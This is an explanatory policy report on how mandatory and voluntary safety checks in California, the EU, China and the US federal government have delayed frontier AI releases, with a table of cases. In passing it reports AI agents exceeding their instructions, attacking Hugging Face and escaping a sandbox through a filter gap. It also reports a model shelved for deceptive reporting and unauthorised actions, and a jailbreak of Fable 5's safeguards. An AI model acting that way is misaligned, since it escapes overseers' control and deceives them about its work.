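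*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims. So far the state's means of checking are limited, because the law gives it summaries and incident reports but no routine right to inspect a company or test a model. The report argues that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

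California legislators introduced stricter bills on 7 December. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, while Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would limit the computing that companies devote to AI research and make them wait before using new models in that research. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported a proposal to place independent auditors inside the leading companies.

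### Has SB 53 delayed a model?

No developer appears to have publicly blamed SB 53 for delaying a release. The law's paperwork is unlikely to have delayed releases at the leading companies. The legislature found that these companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and they could reuse their system cards as release reports.

The law could have contributed to a delay less directly, by making it riskier for a company to ignore its own framework. In August OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. It also said that tighter security for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But OpenAI had a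 framework before SB 53 existed, and its models had just attacked another company, so it had ample reason to slow down without the law.

In the same month OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to extend it. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that complying with the extended law would take extra staff, technology and review committees, which would slow development and could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. Many of those rivals would be exempt, however, if California kept the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

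## How do the European Union and China check models before release?

The European Union gives developers much more detailed instructions than any American state does for assessing a model before release, but it still lets them decide whether the model is safe enough. Chinese officials must accept a chatbot before it opens to the public, and they test mainly for forbidden content.

### The EU's first duties can fall due during training

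The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model to the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). According to the Act's preamble, developers can usually tell before a run ends whether a model will pass the threshold, because they plan training and set aside computing power well in advance (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*).

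The 24-day run in the earlier example would pass 10^25 operations on its third day. Even a developer that had not expected this would have to notify the Commission by day 17, with a week of training still to go. A developer that had planned the run properly would have known this when it reserved the chips, so its notice could be due before training began.

Training does not have to stop while the Commission considers the notice. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer must wait six months after designation before asking the Commission to reconsider.

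*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them as a malicious user would, and to assess and reduce any systemic risks from their development, release or use. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act requires state-of-the-art testing but does not specify how many tests to run, how long they should take or what result is good enough.

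### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in these details, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. The safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk. Its drafters expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies.

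| When | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | Complete its safety framework |
| Within five business days of completing the framework | Give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy |
| During development | Run lighter tests at milestones chosen in advance |
| Before release | Carry out a full risk assessment, normally with outside evaluators |
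| By the day of release | Give the AI Office a model report |
| After release | Monitor the model, report serious incidents and keep the report current |

The framework partly overlaps with the ones American states require, but the Code is stricter about its contents. For each main risk, the company must define measurable tiers of dangerous capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will build a model that reaches the next tier. Given the deadlines in the table, the AI Office should have a new signatory's framework about a week before the company's first release under the Code.

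In the full assessment, the company must consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

American bills on catastrophic risk generally leave out the last of these. For each risk, the company works out how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable under its own criteria. If not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

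Signatories promise to continue developing a model, release it or use it only if they have judged its risks acceptable. On paper, this condition covers training and internal use as well as release, though the full assessment is compulsory only before release and after certain major changes. As under SB 1047, the developer makes the judgment, but it must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. In the earlier virus-planning trial, the measured effect of the model with safeguards was only 2 percentage points, but the confidence interval extended to 15. A company that set its limit at a 10-point increase could not comfortably have relied on that result.

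The Code also suggests giving evaluators enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, with "at least 20 business days" appropriate for most risks and methods. These four weeks of testing usually delay release by less than four weeks. A company that would have tested for two weeks anyway is delayed by at most two more, or not at all if its evaluators can work while engineers finish the product.

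Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company has looked early and found nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A company that starts looking only when the model is ready could therefore spend eight weeks on the search and the tests. It could avoid most of this delay by hiring evaluators during training.

The process is shorter for a model that is no more capable or risky than one that has already been through it. Like the similar comparison in the first version of SB 1047, this exception does little to help the company with the most capable model.

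In the model report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and includes the test results, random samples of the model's answers and any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office can receive the full report up to 15 business days after release if it believes the company is acting in good faith and the company supplies its main reasons for accepting the risks straight away. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months, and it must complete a new assessment before releasing a deliberate change that undermines the previous assessment.

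The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face, which California officials decided was not reportable, appears to count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, which OpenAI has signed.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". If so, it probably requires some work that companies would otherwise have skipped, and that extra work could both delay a release and make it safer.

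### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office does not approve models, so a company that has notified the Commission, finished its assessment and sent its report can release a model without waiting for an answer.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to intervene. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it demand information and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. *Article 93* lets it ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The text uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

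The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $5 billion in revenue described earlier, that is $150 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Delaying its model everywhere for 30 days to add a safeguard would cost the developer about $41 million in sales, which would be worthwhile if it estimated the chance of a maximum fine at more than roughly 27 per cent. If a quarter of its sales were in Europe, delaying the model only there would cost about $10 million and would be worthwhile above a 7 per cent chance. The Act therefore gives companies a good reason to delay a doubtful model in Europe while selling it elsewhere.

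So far the European Commission has moved gently. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as the Commission's "first tool of choice", with formal powers to follow if those fail. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

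The AI Office is small for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 38 on the safety team and 34 on the regulation and compliance team. The Code's drafters had called for 100 people in the safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Developers don't need the office's approval to release a model, so understaffing makes its supervision less thorough but doesn't slow releases.

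The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). The Commission's list includes no leading Chinese developers. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act, but outsiders cannot easily tell what they are doing instead of following the Code.

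The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. Some reports of a delay to the Act refer to this law, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as certain uses in hiring, until December 2027 or later. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, as the National Law Review noted. The law also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own model and clarified the office's inspection powers, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under a transitional rule described in SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*.

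### Has the AI Act made models late in Europe?

Europeans have often waited longer than Americans for new AI products, and critics sometimes blame the AI Act. The best-known cases have other explanations.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Gap | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 10 May 2023, in 180 countries | 13 July 2023 | 64 days | Privacy |
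| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months | Privacy |
| Llama 3.2 vision models | 25 September 2024 | Withheld | None | Privacy, according to press reports |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 days | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 days | None specified |

All of these releases came before August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so those duties cannot have forced the companies to wait. A company might have held something back because it was unsure about the coming rules, but most of these releases faced a more immediate obstacle.

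Google launched Bard first in the United States and Britain, then announced it for most of the world in May 2023. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google's handling of personal data in the EU, said the company had not given it a proper privacy assessment. Google postponed the EU launch and changed the product. In June 2024, the same regulator asked Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta replied that it could not offer a good assistant without that data.

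Meta excluded Europeans from the licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models, blaming the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It complained about regulation in general, but the practical dispute at the time was over training data.

Apple said its release of Apple Intelligence on iPhones in Europe was delayed by the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. An AI safety law would have affected both iPhones and Macs, but the Digital Markets Act applied to the iPhone's operating system and not to the Mac's. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac in October 2024, five months before they got it on the iPhone.

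OpenAI did not explain the gap for Sora in detail. It also held the product back in Britain, which the AI Act does not cover, so the Act is unlikely to have been the whole reason. Privacy, copyright and online safety rules are possible causes, as is a shortage of computing power.

There is less evidence from after August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 to European and American users at the same time on 7 August, five days after the duties began. This shows that a large company could meet the new duties, or thought it could, without holding back its main product in Europe. But OpenAI had prepared the launch long before, and the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, when the real test started. Outsiders may find the results hard to follow because, according to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to say which versions of the companies' models are available in the EU.

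These cases are only a partial guide to an American safety requirement. They show that large companies will withhold a product for months when they face a legal dispute and can earn money elsewhere. American developers would lose much more money by withholding a model from their home market, so they would have a stronger reason to finish the required tests on time. The cases also involved privacy and competition disputes that had little to do with testing a model for dangerous abilities, so the 64 or 154 days cannot be used to estimate how long such tests would take.

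### China's filing system

China's main rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this requirement to almost any chatbot open to the public. The Measures exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they impose no check before training or internal use.

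A company first tests its service, or hires an assessor to do so. It files the results with the cyberspace office of its province, along with documents about its training data and its methods for blocking forbidden content. Provincial officials review the documents and test the service themselves. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, makes the final decision and adds successful services to a public list. The service cannot lawfully open to the public until officials accept the filing. A company that builds an application on someone else's filed model usually needs only a simpler registration with the province.

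The country's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state;
- discrimination;
- commercial wrongdoing, such as stealing trade secrets;
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy;
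- inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate sample of 300 or more questions that it ought not to answer. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of ordinary questions, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that avoids every difficult subject. The company must also have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from its training data.

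American developers said SB 1047's standard of reasonable care lacked definite numbers like these. But the numbers are better suited to screening for offensive or politically unwelcome answers than for catastrophic ones. A model can answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass, even if one of those answers is a workable recipe for a biological weapon.

The 2024 document also told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for these risks. In September 2025, Chinese standards bodies published version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons at greater length. The framework is guidance that companies do not have to satisfy before opening a service. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law,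 in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but does not require models to pass a test for catastrophic risk before release.

### How long filing takes

The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, and the total passed 600 in November 2025. Officials can evidently process many applications, but the totals don't measure how long each company waited. For example, the CAC could accept 20 services a month with an average wait of four months if about 80 applications were in progress at any time.

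The public list shows when the CAC accepted a service but not when the company applied. Separate rules on algorithm filing give officials 30 working days once the papers are complete. The full process for a generative service has no such published limit, and Chinese lawyers commonly advise companies to allow three to six months. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and had needed months to get through. The published pass mark doesn't make the wait predictable, because officials can also ask their own questions.

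The search company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the general public 168 days later, on 31 August. Regulators accepted it in their first group, along with several competitors' chatbots that opened around the same date. The Measures had been in force for only 16 days by then, so officials were still writing the rules for most of the wait. Baidu was also improving the product and testing it with invited users. The wait is therefore better evidence of the delays when a new system starts than of its normal speed. American developers could face a similar wait in the first months of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's testing programme.

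Apple's experience shows how a discretionary approval can become political. Apple planned to use models from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, to offer its AI features in China. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC was holding up the companies' application amid the trade dispute with the United States. Technical testing cannot explain a delay of that kind. The case is relevant to American bills that would require approval for each release, but much less relevant to a bill that set a deadline or let a developer proceed unless officials objected.

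For established Chinese developers, filing does not seem to prevent frequent releases. Between 26 December 2024 and 1 December 2025, DeepSeek published seven notable models or updates, from V3 to V3.2, an average of 57 days apart. That is less than the shortest usual estimate for a single filing. A company could have several applications under way at once, but a simpler possible explanation is that a filing covers a service, and the algorithm rules let a company report changes to the filed information within 10 working days after making them. DeepSeek also published its models' weights, which other people could use without waiting for its own chatbot to change.

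An American legislature could copy this arrangement, reviewing a company's service once and asking only for notice of later changes, which would keep the added delay small. But it would be poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because a company could replace the model behind an accepted chatbot with a far more capable one before anyone had tested it for new dangers.

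## What delays have safety checks caused so far?

No American law yet requires an official's approval before a model is released, so most recorded delays come from developers' own tests. Since June 2026, the federal government has also held back models from two companies, Anthropic by order and OpenAI by request. The delay an outside check adds depends on how long developers test voluntarily.

### Testing by choice, 2023 to 2026

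OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. The company said it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned. Some of that work also made GPT-4 a better product, so the figure overstates the time spent on testing alone. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research for about a year before selling access.

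Competition soon shortened the tests. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its catastrophic risk tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers were getting days to test models, down from months, and that some had less than a week to test o3, a reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. METR, an independent evaluation group, had three weeks to test o3. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its safety documentation about three weeks later.

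The same legal requirement would therefore have delayed some models much more than others. The four weeks of testing that the EU's Code of Practice suggests would have added nothing to GPT-4's schedule but up to three weeks to GPT-4o's.

Developers have sometimes waited longer when they could not undo a mistake. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of the company's first open language model since 2019 to allow more safety tests. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the model's weights back once it had published them. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

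By 2026 the leading companies were again describing weeks of testing, but with far more people and computing power. Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic worked with the American and British governments and several private organisations to attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, to search automatically for ways round the safeguards. Ten thousand such chips could do that search in about three days, so the number of days a test takes is a poor measure of how thorough it is.

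Anthropic had also withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability. In April, it gave the model only to selected partners, The Information reported. The public first got a model of this class when Anthropic released Fable 5 with much stronger safeguards on 9 June, six to ten weeks later, depending on the exact date in April.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

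After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then reviewed the other work job by job. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold that day.

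OpenAI's second reason for caution was that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model, as it announced on 7 August. Under its safety framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month.

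The further evaluation took 25 days, but the delay to the release could have been shorter or longer. OpenAI had not announced a release date, and its engineers could finish other parts of the product during the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the company's framework required it to slow down. This delay counts as mainly voluntary because OpenAI wrote that rule itself, years before SB 53 made it binding.

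A pause in training can be expensive even if it never delays a product. Leaving the 100,000 chips in the earlier example idle for two weeks would waste about $67 million in rent. OpenAI probably lost less per chip because it continued smaller training runs and evaluations and could move computing power to them.

The new monitoring may slow development more over time, because it is needed in every run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the inference being monitored, which is the work of producing a model's outputs. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of inference, because the model must produce a great many answers to learn from. If inference made up 70 per cent of the computing in a 50-day run, monitoring would add 14 per cent, or a week on the same chips. A company could avoid the delay by using more chips. False alarms can also interrupt the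 work, because staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes.

Anthropic, however, said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A law requiring all developers to do safety monitoring like OpenAI's might add little delay at OpenAI and more at companies that do less of it.

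The next pause came after an agent escaped its restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI had given the agent a search task using a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. The agent found a gap in the domain-name filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and again tested the system by attacking it, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

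OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, which is 11 days. Most of the work probably stopped for about half that time. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company decided to pause hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. The headline linked the pause to those incidents, but OpenAI attributed it to the gap in its filter.

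The federal government did not order this pause. President Trump said at the time that the country would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply later than SB 1047's conditions would have, when a developer already has a model to test.

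### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a more autonomous successor to GPT-6 Astra that it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported what it had done.

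Beaumont called this a delay, while Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called it a cancellation. Cancellation is more accurate for the model itself, but the effect on customers was closer to a delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November (covered by Mowshowitz in *AI #195*), two to six weeks after customers could have expected GPT-6.1.

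OpenAI's abandoned launch is the clearest recent case of a test stopping a release. The company had a target month for the launch but abandoned it because its evaluation results were unsatisfactory. Nobody outside the company had to judge the risk. A legal duty to withhold a model that failed such tests would have added no delay, because OpenAI withheld the model anyway.

OpenAI said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It had been releasing models very quickly, and it still launched one flagship model in September and another in November.

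### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, the federal government set out its own plan for checks before release. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which ones were "covered frontier models". Within the same period, agencies were also to create a voluntary framework under which developers could show such models to the government early.

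Most frontier bills choose models differently, by counting computing operations. Under this scheme, a small model that was unusually good at hacking could be covered, which would address Newsom's objection to SB 1047. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if it was bad at hacking. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer also cannot work out in advance whether its model will be covered, though it can ask the government during development.

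Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access. Many summaries misstated when the 30-day period ends. Scientific American described it as up to 30 days before companies release their models more widely, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* mentioned review before release to the public.

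The difference could affect a launch schedule considerably. Suppose a developer gives the government access on 1 September and both sides use the full period. The trusted partners get the model on 1 October. If they have it to themselves for two weeks, the public gets it on 15 October, 44 days after the government did. The added delay could be small, since the developer might have spent most of those weeks on its own tests anyway.

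Nothing in the order's section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A White House official later said that the order bars mandatory licensing, but the text only stops agencies from basing a licence on that section. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one ten days later to impose export controls on Anthropic's models. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court to hold officials to the 30 days.

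The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted that it set up extensive procedures, including a review period managed by the government. A company that wants good relations with the government, or fears export controls, may not feel free to refuse.

An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted only 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The White House called off a signing ceremony on 21 May over worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft.

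Accounts differ on whether the draft was mandatory, but it probably was not, at least on paper. The Washington Times (2026) described its early access as voluntary. The two notable differences BGR found between the draft and the signed order were the shorter period and a role for the Secretary of Commerce. BGR would surely have listed a change from compulsory to voluntary review as well. The reports of a mandatory draft may reflect how hard companies expected it would be to refuse a 90-day review.

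The agencies finalised the framework in August but have not published it. Outsiders therefore cannot check how good a model must be at hacking to qualify, or how long trusted partners normally have access before the public does. The secrecy also makes it harder to rule out political favouritism.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and before the framework existed. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

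At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The stated reason was national security. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details, and officials described the evidence only verbally. The company later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

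Anthropic disputed the significance of this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, while the government has not published the evidence behind its directive.

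The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Fable 5's customers had used the model for only three days before losing access for 19. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back waited at least 14 days, and some other partners, including foreign ones, waited longer.

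Anthropic changed one safeguard, working with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment seems inconsistent with the decision to take the model off the market.

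Engineering explains only part of the 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). During that time, Anthropic also offered to give officials earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, and set aside computing power for government tests. Anthropic did not need to settle any of this to block one technique.

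The suspension also shows the limits of testing before release. The American government helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, yet the disputed technique still emerged within days of the release. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such techniques, and warned that recalling models over narrow techniques would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

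Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a shared way to judge severity, which might prevent a similar dispute. It would score a technique by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things.

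Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would come closer to that standard, and a few minor software flaws would probably not count as an imminent catastrophic risk. But a provisional order could last 45 days, more than twice as long as the June controls.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

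On 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said the government had asked it to start with a small group of partners, and that it had told officials who they were. According to DW, the officials were worried that foreign armies or intelligence services could exploit software flaws found by AI models.

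CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI announced that night that it would launch the model on Thursday. A White House official denied any approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

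The government's request delayed the release by at most 13 days, the length of the preview. The delay may have been shorter, because OpenAI also had its own reasons for a phased release. It said that the model was a large step up in ability and that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use it. It also wanted to find out whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Without the request, it might have held a shorter preview or none. OpenAI said it did not think "this kind of government access process" should become the long-term default.

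There appears to be no public account of OpenAI changing any safeguard because of the government's tests. CAISI may have found nothing that needed fixing, or OpenAI may have fixed something without announcing it. The company had said it would use feedback from the preview to reduce unnecessary blocking, so some changes may have loosened the safeguards. Without a published result, outsiders cannot tell what effect the 13 days had.

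OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and formally it was, but the government had just forced its main rival to withdraw two models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already been working with officials on the release before the withdrawal. Fear of the same treatment therefore cannot fully explain the company's cooperation, though it may explain why OpenAI agreed to a kind of release it disliked.

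### The delays compared

| Case | Cause | Length | Voluntary or compelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Safety work and product development after training | About 7 months | Voluntary | Released in March 2023 |
| OpenAI's open-weight models, 2025 | Further safety tests | About 3 weeks | Voluntary | Released in August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Skill at hacking | 6 to 10 weeks until Fable 5 | Voluntary | Public got a newer model with stronger safeguards |
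| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Report of a way round its safeguards | 19 days without access | Compelled | New classifier, which also blocks more harmless requests |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Same report | At least 14 days without access, longer for some partners | Compelled | Access restored in stages |
| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | Government concern about hacking | At most 13 days | Voluntary in form, at the government's request | Released; no published change to safeguards |
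| OpenAI's first training pause, disclosed in August 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face and signs of Astra's hacking ability | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Voluntary | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Possible critical hacking ability | 25 days of further evaluation; delay to release unknown | Mainly voluntary | Released with stronger safeguards |
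| OpenAI's second training pause, September 2026 | Agent reached the live internet | 11 days for the first run, probably less for other work | Voluntary | Frontier training cut off from the live internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in two internal evaluations | Never released; 2 to 6 weeks until GPT-6.2 | Voluntary | Cancelled |

Adding up these figures would overstate the total delay, because OpenAI's first pause probably overlapped with the extra work on Astra, and its second pause was still in force when it cancelled GPT-6.1. The best measurements are for the open-weight models and GPT-6.1, because their planned release dates are at least roughly known. For most of the other models, outsiders can see how long a check took but not when the company would otherwise have released the model.

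The government's interventions were shorter than several of the voluntary delays, but two cases are too few to show how long a regular review would take. Officials were improvising in June, and both companies gave them unusual attention. Each day of delay also disrupted Fable 5's customers more than those waiting for GPT-5.6, who could keep using GPT-5.5. Fable 5's customers had already begun to build on the model when it became unavailable on a Friday evening.

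## How much would a mandatory review slow development?

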